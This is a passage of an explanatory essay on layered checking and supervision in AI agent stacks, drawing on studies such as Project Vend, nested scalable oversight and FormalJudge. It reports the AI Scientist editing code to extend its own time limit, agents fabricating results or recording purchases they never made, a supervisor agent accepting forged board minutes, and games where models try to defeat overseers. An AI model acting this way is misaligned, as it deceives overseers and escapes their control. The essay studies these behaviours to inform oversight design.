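Giving the older checkers a stronger model made them miss fewer failures but raise many more false alarms. The Universal Verifier missed almost no failures and raised fewer false alarms than the others did with the same model, so its design helped, but the table doesn't show which part. Rosset and colleagues estimate that about half of the improvement in agreement with people came from better criteria, and the rest from changes such as better screenshot selection. They don't give a separate figure for writing the criteria before seeing the run. They also used these 140 runs to develop the checker, so its scores are probably higher here than they would be on new runs.

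In a second test, outside annotators judged 106 runs, each before and after reading the Universal Verifier's verdict. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Before the annotators read the verdicts, their agreement with the verifier was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between the annotators themselves. After they read the verdicts, their agreement with the verifier rose to 0.63. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but this holds only for the judgments people made after reading its verdicts.

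The annotators changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure, which the checker had also judged them to be. One annotator admitted crediting an agent that found a list of maps but never gave it to the user. Some of the checker's apparent false alarms were therefore errors that people had missed. But the annotators may also have deferred to a detailed argument, and they had the checker's criteria from the start.

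In the sales example, a checker like this would write its criteria from the director's message. It would include the returns, but it might still interpret "last quarter" as April to June.

### What a step should do and what it does

*SkillSpec* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that agents reuse. For each step in a skill, a language model describes what the step should do, based on the surrounding instructions but not the step itself. It separately describes what the step does, with some or all of the surrounding instructions hidden so that it is less likely to read the intended behaviour into the code. SkillSpec then compares the two descriptions, and another model tests each suspected defect.

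The instructions for one skill described combining several audio files into one. The code did so but also deleted the originals. Another skill was supposed to perform a security audit, but its code did no analysis and always returned "success" with an empty list of findings. A check that only ran the code would have passed this second skill.

Zhang and colleagues used SkillSpec to examine 515 skills and confirmed 763 defects in 239 of them. Two of the researchers confirmed by hand 61.2% of the suspected defects that had passed the automatic test. The team couldn't tell how many defects SkillSpec missed, because the total is unknown. A language model classed 149 of the confirmed defects as wrong objectives or behaviour in the workflow. These are the closest to planner errors, and SkillSpec could find them because other parts of the skill described the intent correctly.

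Writing the two descriptions mainly reduced false alarms. On 43 skills, a model that looked for defects directly reported 281, of which the researchers confirmed 130. SkillSpec, which writes the descriptions, reported 207, of which they confirmed 118. It therefore raised 62 fewer false alarms but found 12 fewer real defects.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the declared intent is what the user wants. If the director's message were the declared intent, SkillSpec's method could expose a brief that ignored returns. If the planner's specification were the declared intent and it said "April to June", the work would match it and the method would find nothing wrong. Before using this method in a stack, a developer has to decide whose text counts as the declared intent.

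### A question back to the principal

If the request has two reasonable readings, the checker can ask which one is right. "Do you mean April to June or May to July?" would take the sales director a few seconds to answer. Under Rosset and colleagues' scoring rules, an agent that asks for necessary information missing from a task succeeds, while one that makes an assumption fails if the result doesn't match what the user meant.

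*SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) describes software-writing agents that can pause to ask a human specialist about ambiguous requirements. The specialist also reviews the plan before work begins. On four software projects, human review reduced defects from 0.47 to 0.03 per task and raised the share of passing tests from 96.5% to 99.75%. It also increased rework, from one round to an average of 2.5.

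That is a large effect, but the reviewer revised the plans rather than only answering questions, so the experiment can't show how much questions alone would help. Four projects is also a small sample. In a follow-up with a smaller model, Carbowitz and Kumar scored only the plans and found that human review raised their coverage of the requirements from 88.75% to 95%. The reviewer added missing cases and settled requirements that were vague in the request. But a specialist who isn't the principal may have to guess what the principal wants.

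An agent also has to realise that it should ask. None of the agents in the factory study did, even when they misread the task. A checker that writes down its own reading of the request before it sees the plan can ask whenever the plan follows a different one. If both agents assume the calendar quarter, the checker won't see a difference to ask about, so it is safer for the checker to list every reasonable reading.

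### Checks on the plan itself

Some systems check the plan before anyone carries it out. SPOQ scores each plan on ten measures, including whether its tasks are small enough, whether their dependencies form a loop, and whether they cover all the success criteria. The plan must average at least 95 out of 100 and score at least 90 on every measure. Carbowitz and Kumar chose the measures and thresholds, but the success criteria are part of the plan. If a plan's success criterion were a correct sales total for April to June, a plan to add up sales for those months could get full marks for coverage even if the user had asked for different months.

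In their experiment, tasks had an average of 0.34 defects without validation, 0.29 when a reviewer checked only the code, and 0.20 with the full system. The full system also organised the work differently, so the plan check may not account for all of the drop from 0.29 to 0.20. The fully automatic version had 0.47 defects per task in the experiment on human review, which used the same four projects, so scores from the two experiments aren't comparable.

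A separate comparison suggests that structured planning reduces omissions. SPOQ's plans covered 99.75% of the requirements, compared with 93% for ordinary plans. The researchers scored coverage against the full requirements given to the planner, which is a better standard than the plan's own success criteria.

The planner in *Meta-Agent* writes the criteria for each agent along with the plan. Before the run, a verifier simulates each agent on sample inputs and checks whether the outputs meet that agent's specification. Some failures at this stage lead the system to divide the task differently. During the run, the system replans only the part affected by a structural failure, meaning one that no agent in the plan could plausibly fix.

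Meta-Agent scored 82.7 on a reading benchmark with verification and 75.6 without it. Each score comes from a single run, and the paper doesn't count the structural faults that the system found. The wrong quarter would not be among them, because it causes no failure for the system to classify.

### The power to stop the work

Suppose the sales checker reads the director's message and flags the quarter as possibly wrong. If it can report only to the planner, the planner can dismiss the report or make a new plan with the same dates. Meta-Agent has this weakness because it sends structural faults back to the planning stage. Systems in the 95-run study also often responded to a problem without fully removing the error that caused it.

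The checker must be able to report to someone other than the planner, and the work has to wait for an answer. SPOQ has part of this, because a plan that fails its checks can't proceed until someone revises it or the human specialist overrides the score and gives a reason. The specialist is outside the planner's control and can also change the plan.

A checker that is allowed to stop the work doesn't need the power to rewrite the brief. At the second company, whose fiscal year follows the calendar, April to June is correct. A checker that changed those dates to May to July would make the brief wrong, while one that paused to ask would cause a short delay.

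*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement in which the planner has no authority of its own. The principal, or a policy service the principal trusts, approves a root contract. The contract lists the outcomes the task requires or forbids, the resources agents may use and the sequences of actions they may take. Whenever the planner adds a subgoal, replaces one or delegates it to another agent, it must submit evidence that the change stays within the contract, and its explanation in ordinary language doesn't count. A checker outside the planner can allow the change, deny it or report that it can't decide. The checker checks again immediately before any protected action takes effect.

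In one example, an agent has to find out why a software release failed. It may select an unreviewed version of the software, record a review, and send public traffic to that version, but it may not send traffic to a version that nobody has reviewed. If the planner replaces its goal with "production responds" and drops the review, each remaining action is still permitted, so a check on single actions would allow them all. The contract check rejects the new goal before any traffic moves.

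Zhu and Wang tested the method on 48 pairs of cases, each with one version that drifted away from the contract and one that stayed within it. The system prevented every forbidden outcome and completed all 48 legitimate versions. They designed the cases for tasks with a fixed vocabulary of states and actions, so the perfect score doesn't show how the method would handle a loosely worded request.

The method could protect the sales director if her contract gave the period as 1 May to 31 July. The checker would then deny a subgoal for April to June, whatever reason the planner gave. But someone has to turn "last quarter's sales" into dates, and Zhu and Wang's method does not cover that step. If software fills in April to June and the director approves it without looking, every later check will enforce the wrong period. A contract helps her most if it shows her the dates before work begins, since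 she is more likely to notice that "1 April to 30 June" is wrong than that her own phrase could be misread.

### Are independent checks worth the trouble?

An independent checker costs more than one that applies a list of tests, raises false alarms, and can misread the request. The cost varies widely. The Universal Verifier made 65 model calls for a typical run, but 57 of them examined screenshots, which a checker of a short written brief wouldn't need to do. SkillSpec cost about $2.59 per skill, nearly three quarters of it for writing and comparing the descriptions. That is cheap for a skill that thousands of people will use, but it would be expensive to check a single sales figure at that price.

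False alarms are a bigger problem if each one becomes a question to the principal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 results are wrong and a checker has the Universal Verifier's error rates from the first test. It would reject 99 of the wrong results and 288 of the right ones, so the director would get 387 questions, about three in four of them unnecessary. She would soon stop reading them carefully. Those rates come from finished web tasks and could be quite different for briefs, but a checker that can interrupt people needs a much lower rate of false alarms than one that only triggers another automatic check.

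The checker can also misread the request. Rosset and colleagues report a rule against criteria that test a related quantity instead of the one requested, such as the number of remote job postings when the user asked how many people work remotely. Even with identical prompts, the Universal Verifier's agreement with people ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 because the model wrote different criteria each time. In SkillSpec, 135 of the 197 false alarms about workflows came from reading too much into the instructions, for example treating an optional suggestion as a requirement.

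A wrong reading by the checker does less harm if the checker can only pause and ask the director. If the planner reads the request as May to July and the checker reads it as April to June, the director can settle it in one reply, whichever is wrong. If both wrongly choose April to June, the error gets through, so a second reading of the request is useful only if it sometimes differs from the first.

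## Does it help to put another supervisor above the planner?

Another supervisor helps if it can detect errors that the existing checkers can't. If it has the same information and makes the same assumptions, it catches a few errors they missed by chance, but it also wrongly rejects more work.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how quickly the benefit runs out. Suppose a share *c* of errors is invisible to every layer of checking, perhaps because every layer relies on the planner's account of the request. Each layer catches a share *q* of the other errors, independently of the other layers. The share of errors that gets past *n* layers is then:

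missed = c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

Extra layers shrink only the second term. If *c* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.5, one layer misses 70% of errors, two miss 55% and three miss 47.5%, and adding more layers never brings the miss rate below 40%.

Meanwhile, each added layer increases false alarms. If each layer wrongly rejects 5% of correct work, and one rejection is enough to stop a result, three layers reject 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of correct work. The table applies these rates to 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong.

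| Layers | Wrong results caught, of 100 | Right results rejected, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 |
| 2 | 45 | 88 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 128 |
| 10 | 59.9 | 361 |

The first layer raises three false alarms for every two errors it catches. The third raises more than five for every additional error it catches. A developer could avoid most false alarms by stopping a result only when all three layers flag it, but then they would catch only 7.5% of the errors.

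Lowering *c* helps much more than adding layers. If the developer gave the checkers the original request and this cut *c* from 0.4 to 0.2, two layers would miss 40% of errors. With *c* at 0.4, no number of layers could do better than that. The model also assumes that layers miss visible errors independently. Measured correlations between AI models suggest that they wouldn't, so extra layers would probably help less than the model predicts.

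### Reviewer or manager?

A supervisor above the planner can be a reviewer or a manager. A reviewer compares the plan with the user's request and objects if they don't match. A manager takes the request from the user and tells the planner what to do.

Adding a manager moves the planner's problem up a level, because the manager now interprets the request. Suppose the sales director's company adds one to its stack, and the manager wrongly takes "last quarter's sales" to mean April to June. The planner now receives those dates in a brief, just as the worker and the checker do. It divides up the work correctly, but every agent below the manager is using the wrong dates.

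A manager can catch some of the planner's errors and still make the stack worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a planner alone reads 90% of requests correctly. A reviewer that catches half of its errors raises the share to 95%, ignoring false alarms. A manager may also catch half of the planner's errors, but if it passes on only 90% of requests correctly, the share falls to 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. With He's rough estimate that one brief in sixteen goes off-target at each handoff, the share would be 89%, still slightly below the planner alone.

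A supervisor doesn't get more information by being above the planner, either. If the planner reports only that sales last quarter were 10.5 million dollars, a supervisor that reads the report has less information than the checker at the bottom, which at least had the dates.

### Chains of overseers

Researchers have studied a different kind of chain for supervising very capable AI systems. A trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would work.

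They began with single steps. In four games, one model acted as overseer and another, which they had told to defeat the oversight, acted as its opponent. They played nearly all pairings of 14 models and converted the win rates into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If the overseer's score is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

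The overseer wins half the time if the scores are equal, and 9% of the time if its score is 400 points lower. Each model has a separate score for each role, since a model that is good at finding a hidden fault may not be good at hiding one.

Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with the models' general capability, measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which model gives the better answer. They expected a model's score in a role to stay flat until the model could play the game at all, then rise in a straight line and level off once extra capability stopped helping. Results from a simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly matched this pattern, although weaker models deviated from it.

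The last column of the table gives their estimates for a chain that must cover a 400-point gap in general capability between the first overseer and the final system. For each game, they chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success.

| Game | What the overseer had to do | Which side gained more from capability | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group find its one hidden opponent | Overseer | 13.5% |
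| Debate | Judge which of two models was arguing for the right answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Recognise a program with a hidden fault | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI under its company's control | Overseer | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right half the time by picking a side at random, while an overseer in the other games had almost no chance of winning by luck. Debate's much better figure is therefore not directly comparable with the others.

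All four estimates go beyond what the researchers observed. The weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, so a gap of 400 points requires extending the fitted lines past the data. The researchers also assumed that skill doesn't level off. They tested only single steps and calculated the success of longer chains from those results.

### When do more steps help?

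In nested oversight, every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. Adding a step narrows the gap between each overseer and the system it oversees and makes each contest easier for the overseer, but it also adds another contest that an overseer can lose.

This calculation compares the two effects using the formula from Engels and colleagues. The total gap is again 400 points, and each point of general capability adds one point to a model's score in either role. The rows differ in how large an advantage the game gives the overseer over an equally capable opponent.

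| Overseer's advantage | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 200 points | 24% | 25% | 21% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% |

If the game gives the overseer no advantage, each extra step lowers the chance of success, so a single step is provably best. The same is true when the game is very hard for the overseer. Extra steps can help when the advantage is large and the gap is wide. In some of the researchers' calculations, the chance of success rose from about 5% with one step to about 95% with the best number of steps.

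The best number of steps also depended on how each side improved with capability. In Backdoor Code, the overseer started with an advantage, but its opponent gained more from extra capability. Two steps were best for some middle-sized gaps, and one step was best for larger ones. More capable opponents won more often because more of their hidden faults worked. Their working faults were no more likely to get past the overseer.

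In this chain, each model oversees a stronger one, whereas the planner in an agent stack has authority over the agents below it and may well be the strongest model there. The opponents in the games were also trying to win, while a planner that misreads a request is making an honest mistake, so the percentages don't apply to agent stacks. Most of the models date from 2023 or 2024. Engels and colleagues also point out that telling a model to behave badly may not make it act as a badly trained one would.

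Every link has to hold in a stack of agents too, at least where each agent tells the next what to do. If three agents in turn each pass on a request correctly 90% of the time, it reaches the bottom intact 73% of the time. When agents review work instead, only one of them has to catch an error. A supervisor that both gives instructions and reviews results can introduce errors as well as catch them, which is why the manager in the earlier example could lower the success rate.

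An advantage at the task itself also matters in an agent stack. In the games, that advantage came from what each side had to do and how well it did it. A supervisor might have a similar advantage if comparing a plan with a request is easier than writing the plan, but it doesn't gain one just by being called a supervisor.

Engels and colleagues treat the steps as independent but acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, so that errors grow or shrink along the chain. If one misunderstanding affects several steps at once, multiplying their separate chances gives the wrong answer. The share *c* in the layer model represents such shared failures.

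### A chief executive for a vending machine

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes what happened when the company put a supervisor above Claudius, an agent that ran a shop selling snacks and other items in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and worked alone. It lost money, partly because it offered discounts indiscriminately and gave away too many items.

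For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It also added a chief-executive agent called Seymour Cash, meant to put more pressure on Claudius to perform and to stop the giveaways. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a chat channel. In one message, Cash told Claudius that every financial decision needed Cash's approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%, which made Cash a reviewer as well as a manager.

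After Cash arrived, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. Cash also turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

But Cash approved such requests about eight times as often as it denied them, or roughly 89% of the time. That rate alone doesn't prove that Cash was a poor judge, since some customers may have deserved the money. It is harder to excuse that refunds tripled and store credits doubled, because both give up all the revenue, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic reports how often these things happened but not their total cost, so the shop may have given away more or less than before. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money in spite of the chief executive.

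A rule against discounts was perhaps too narrow. The shop needed to stop giving up revenue without a good reason, and a refund can cost more than a discount without breaking the rule. If that explains the change, a checker applying Cash's criteria would never find the fault in them.

Claudius and Cash ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many weaknesses and blind spots. In one case, an engineer asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Cash praised the idea and drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. Neither agent saw a problem. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee told them that a 1958 American law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts.

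Both agents missed the problem. Cash had the authority to stop the contract, since it cancelled it as soon as a person who happened to know about the law mentioned it. The law is public and at least Claudius, if not both agents, could search the web, so they probably had access to the information but couldn't recognise the problem. Another copy of the same model above Cash might well have approved the contract too.

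Staff sometimes found in the morning that Cash and the agent it supervised had chatted all night, moving from business to "eternal transcendence". More forceful instructions eventually stopped this. But a supervisor that shares such a long conversation with a worker loses the fresh context that helped checkers in Watts and Sokol's experiment.

### What did improve the shop?

Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures. In the first phase, when a customer asked for a new product, Claudius tended to reply at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second phase, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools first. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but both became more realistic.

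New tools also helped. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for an item, so Claudius was less likely to sell at a loss. Claudius could also compare suppliers in a web browser, track customers and orders in a database, and collect payment before ordering an item. A person still had to approve purchases because Anthropic didn't give Claudius access to a payment interface.

These changes gave Claudius facts that it had previously lacked or ignored. Cash could tell it to avoid losses, but with the purchase price on the screen, Claudius could see whether a particular sale would lose money. The purchase price came from a record, so it didn't depend on either agent's judgment.

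Anthropic had more success with another new agent, Clothius, which took over some work from Claudius instead of supervising it. Clothius designed and ordered custom products such as T-shirts and stress balls. Anthropic thinks this worked partly because the two agents had clearly separate roles, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

The business as a whole did well. Late in the second phase, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, even though the shop had expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic changed the models, instructions, tools and agents over the same period, and it didn't run an identical shop without Cash for comparison. The staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. The experiment therefore can't show how much any one change contributed, which weakens both the case for Cash and the case against it.

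The project's human overseers also had to give control back to the chief-executive agent, Cash, after a vote on its name went wrong. An employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a large group had voted for a particular name. Claudius then confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive and announced that a staff member, Mihir, had won the job. Cash was nominally at the top of the shop's stack but could not secure its own position.

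### A forged board decision

Anthropic also let journalists test both versions of the shop. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the first version, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had no supervisor. Nearly 70 of the newspaper's staff joined its chat channel and talked Claudius into setting all prices to zero and buying a PlayStation 5, which it gave away.

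After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Cash. Claudius could now place orders worth up to $80 without a person's approval. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests.

One reporter then posted forged company documents in which a board suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales.

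The first response was good. Claudius warned Cash that the minutes appeared fabricated and that somebody was trying to usurp its authority. Cash told Claudius not to accept instructions based on them unless one of four named people confirmed that the meeting had taken place. If nobody did, Claudius was to denounce the documents publicly.

After the two agents talked further, however, Cash accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything in the machine became free again. The Wall Street Journal doesn't report that any of the four people confirmed the meeting, and it doesn't explain why Cash gave in.

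Unlike most errors in this field, this was a deliberate attack, staged by the newspaper for a story. Still, it shows that detecting a fault isn't enough. Both agents suspected the forgery, and Cash proposed a sensible test, but nothing stopped it from abandoning the test later. If the software had kept prices fixed until one of the four people answered, Cash's change of position wouldn't have mattered.

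Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have failed because instructions and conversation had filled its context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once). A full window would make it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals and limits. Anthropic also said the model in the experiment had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. If a long conversation was the cause, another supervisor that joined the same conversation would probably have failed in the same way.

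A later test suggests that newer agents may resist forgeries better. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) describes Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that had to buy supplies for a Fortune conference. About 25 editors and reporters tried to break it. One sent a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff and claimed a request had official approval, but Vendo rejected it.

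Vendo had more trouble with ordinary work. While handling dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. A supervisor reading Vendo's notes would have believed the purchases were complete, and so would a second supervisor reading the first one's summary. Either could have found the error by looking for an order confirmation from the shop.

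Andon Labs has kept the hierarchy in its larger businesses. According to Lichtenberg, a lead agent in each of its shops and cafés acts as chief executive, while agents below it handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said the agents work best when the business is simple, and that the vending machine still does better than the shops and cafés. The article doesn't compare stacks with and without a lead agent, so it doesn't show whether the extra level helps.

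### Three tiers of watchdogs

Gas Town, the software engineer Steve Yegge's system for coordinating coding agents, had many more supervisors. Its documentation, Gas Town (2026), says it could comfortably handle 20 to 30 agents. The user told a planner, called the Mayor, what to build. The Mayor divided the request into tasks, gave them to worker agents and summarised the results.

A chain of watchdogs keeps the agents running. At the top, an ordinary program sends a signal every three minutes. It starts an agent called Boot, which checks on a second agent, the Deacon. The Deacon patrols all the projects and checks on agents called Witnesses, which each watch the workers on one project. If a worker gets stuck, the Witness can prompt it to continue or hand its work to a fresh session.

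Gas Town's *Daemon/Boot/Deacon Watchdog Chain* explains that the system needs language models in this chain because an ordinary program can't easily tell whether an agent is stuck or just thinking. Boot starts afresh at every signal, so it can judge the condition of the long-running Deacon without carrying the same long history.

The user can also see a list of agents that may need help. It sorts them into five states.

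| State | Condition |
|---|---|
| GUPP violation | Has work but has made no progress for a long time |
| Stalled | Has work but is making less progress |
| Zombie | Its terminal session has died |
| Working | Is active and progressing normally |
| Idle | Has no work |

None of these states depends on whether the agent is doing the right work. A worker that steadily builds the wrong feature is still "working". In the layer model, the watchdogs may catch nearly all crashed agents, but *c* is close to 1 for a mistaken goal. It would stay close to 1 if a fourth tier checked for the same signs of activity.

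Another part of Gas Town, called the Refinery, did check the code itself. Workers couldn't add their changes directly to the main version of a project. Instead, the Refinery collected changes into batches and ran checks on them. If a batch failed, the Refinery split it to find the faulty change and added the good ones to the main version.

Those checks can catch execution errors, but Gas Town doesn't describe any agent comparing the Mayor's tasks with the user's original request. The user would have to notice any misunderstanding while reading the Mayor's summary or reviewing the work.

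benn's *gas town* quotes Yegge's description of a system in which "most work gets done; some work gets lost" and speed matters most. He didn't promise careful supervision. That may be reasonable for a developer who can easily replace lost work. It is less reasonable when the goal is wrong, because repeating the work faster only produces more unwanted work.

### How Gas Town fell apart

Yegge's public comments suggest that Gas Town depended heavily on one family of models. In an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2026), he said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the model that got the system launched. In a passage from August 2026 that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that Gas Town had worked brilliantly up to Opus 4.6 but "fell apart at the seams" with Opus 4.7.

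According to Yegge, the newer model always had "just two more things" to do, and kept tinkering with Gas Town itself instead of doing real work. This continued, and he says that the system "effectively burned down". He adds that Gas Town had other problems too, and that the new model was only the final cause of its failure.

The watchdogs may not have helped much with this habit. An agent that keeps making small improvements is active and its session is alive, so Gas Town could easily have classed it as working. Telling it to continue would have been the wrong remedy. But the passage doesn't say what the watchdogs reported, or whether the Mayor, the workers or the watchdogs had the habit.

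Yegge also says that he only used Gas Town to build Gas Town. That would have made the fault harder to recognise, because changing Gas Town was also the assigned work. A supervisor would have needed to know which changes he wanted, which a record of the agents' activity couldn't show.

If the Mayor and the watchdogs all ran on the new model, one update changed every level of the stack. A checker that shared the habit might have thought two more improvements were sensible. Gas Town supports agents from several developers, so a user could have put a different model in some roles, but Yegge doesn't say in the passage whether he tried this.

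All this is one developer's account of his own project, without logs or a controlled comparison. His earlier remarks were also more positive. In *Steve’s Press*, Yegge quotes himself from a May 2026 article saying that most of the architecture "has been stable". He had expected it to become simpler as models improved, but it hadn't. His earlier and later remarks may be compatible, since an architecture can stay the same while the agents in it start behaving differently.

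An agent in Gas Town that hit an obstacle could report it to the Deacon, which could pass it to the Mayor and, if it was serious enough, to the human user. But an agent can only report an obstacle it recognises, so one that is making two more improvements without difficulty has nothing to report.

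## Where can the chain of checkers stop?

A chain of checkers has to stop at something people accept without a further check, such as the principal's own word, a test result or a proof. If every checker needed its own checker, the chain would go on forever or form a circle, with agents checking one another. The same problem arises when people give reasons for a belief, and philosophers call it the Münchhausen trilemma.

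In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) discusses the Roman poet Juvenal's doubt that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife. Hurwicz considers an endless chain of guardians watching guardians impractical, because the number of guardians is finite and, even if each one watches several others, their capacity for watching can run out. In an agent stack, extra layers also can't catch an error that none of them can detect.

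Yet people enforce many rules fairly well, and Hurwicz describes some places where the chain stops in practice. A car park can have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, and the spikes need no guard. More often, the chain ends with a person, such as an honest judge, who supports the rules and has the power to discourage misconduct by lower guardians. Hurwicz calls such people "intervenors" and thinks they exist but are rare.

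An agent stack has rough equivalents of both. Tests and proofs work like the spikes, and the principal is the obvious intervenor. But someone has to decide what the tests and proofs should check, and the principal needs time to review a case.

### The person who made the request

The principal is the natural last check on a planner, because the planner's job is to do what the principal wants. No one above the sales director has to confirm that she meant May to July. But to catch the error, she has to notice that the stack used other dates, and in the wrong-quarter run she receives only a total, without the dates it covers.

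For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) studied how people review agents' work in a computational biology lab that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know how an agent is likely to fail, can see what it did, and can control what it may do. The builders of the agents they observed mostly added ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, and gave less attention to the knowledge a person needs to use them.

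The amount of material to read is one obstacle. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. Its five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading, to produce one short answer.

A reviewer who reads only the answer can miss a serious fault. In one of the lab's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the whole group instead of averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the flies. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the result fell within the benchmark's tolerance. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

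Some faults are quicker to see. Another task was to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher plotted both and looked for two lines that rise and fall in turn. The stack could give the sales director a similar aid by printing "1 April to 30 June" beside the total. But the researcher also described an error that his plot wouldn't reveal. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame.

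The principal could also prevent misreadings by writing a more detailed request. The lab's researchers disagreed about how much detail to include, because a prompt that spells out the whole method does part of the agent's work for it. For example, a director who has to specify every date and exclusion is doing much of the planner's job. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt but used more tokens with a detailed one.

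Passi and Singh expect review to get harder as agents improve, because people grow complacent when a system is nearly always right. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from fieldwork cases, and they don't measure how many errors people catch. The researchers in the lab were experts who examined runs afterwards and had time to do it properly, so a busy manager would probably catch fewer errors than they did.

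A company that relies on human review therefore has to give somebody the time, expertise and authority to stop an agent. Passi and Singh warn that without these, that person may take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing.

### Tests and proofs

A test, such as whether code compiles, can end the chain because its result doesn't depend on a model's opinion. This works only if the agent can't change the test. Passi and Singh recall that when experiments by Sakana AI's "AI Scientist" ran past a time limit in 2024, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

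Someone also has to choose the right test. The tolerance check in the fruit-fly task worked as designed, but it covered only the final number, not the method.

Formal proof is stricter than an ordinary test, but it still requires translating the request into rules. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that uses language models to translate the request and a solver to reach the verdict. In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800. If the traveller flies, the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival.

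FormalJudge breaks the request into small questions about what the agent did, such as what the trip cost and when the flight arrives. Ordinary code extracts the answers it can from the booking records, and a language model answers the remaining questions, given only the relevant part of the record. The system then writes the facts and rules in Dafny, a programming language built for proofs, and a solver called Z3 checks whether the facts satisfy every rule.

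The agent in the example paid $450 for the flight and $300 for the hotel, which meets the budget rule. But the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on 15 March, so the trip breaks the date rule and FormalJudge rejects it.

The example also contains a wrong translation. The user asked for the hotel to start on the day of arrival, but the printed rule requires only that check-in be no earlier than arrival. The solver would correctly prove that a booking from 18 March satisfies this rule, but the traveller would have no room for the first two nights.

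Likewise, if a model translates the sales director's "last quarter" as 1 April to 30 June, Z3 will confirm that the worker used those dates.

The table averages the accuracy that Zhou and colleagues report for seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judging model.

| Benchmark | What the checker had to detect | Model judges directly | Model writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
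| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe actions | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench | Broken requirements in orders and bookings | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers | Made-up results | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge reports an average gain of 16.6% over direct judgment, although the figures in its table average nearly 18 points. The gain was smallest on VitaBench, whose tasks come closest to checking work against a user's request. FormalJudge's verdicts still differed from the reference labels in a quarter of those cases.

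The labels are a weakness too. Language models supplied them for the two benchmarks on safety and user requirements, and one of those models was Claude Opus 4.5, which was also the judge in the experiment. The score for a proof-based checker therefore depends on the judgments of language models, including the one it uses itself.

The Deceivers labels are more reliable, because the researchers deliberately broke the agents' tools in the runs they expected to be deceptive. They counted such a run as deceptive if the agent gave a substantive answer without admitting the problem. One of FormalJudge's rules checks for almost exactly that combination. The 93.7% shows how well the method can work when the right criterion is already known, but a planner may choose the wrong one.

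Formal feedback also helped agents correct themselves. Over three rounds of revision, Claude Opus 4.5's score for safe behaviour rose from 70.7% to 99.8%. But if the rule is wrong, such precise feedback could do harm, because a worker that had found the correct sales figure would revise it until it matched the figure for April to June.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of FormalJudge's remaining errors arise when language models break down the request or extract the facts, and that formal verification alone can't solve this problem.

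### Agents that check one another

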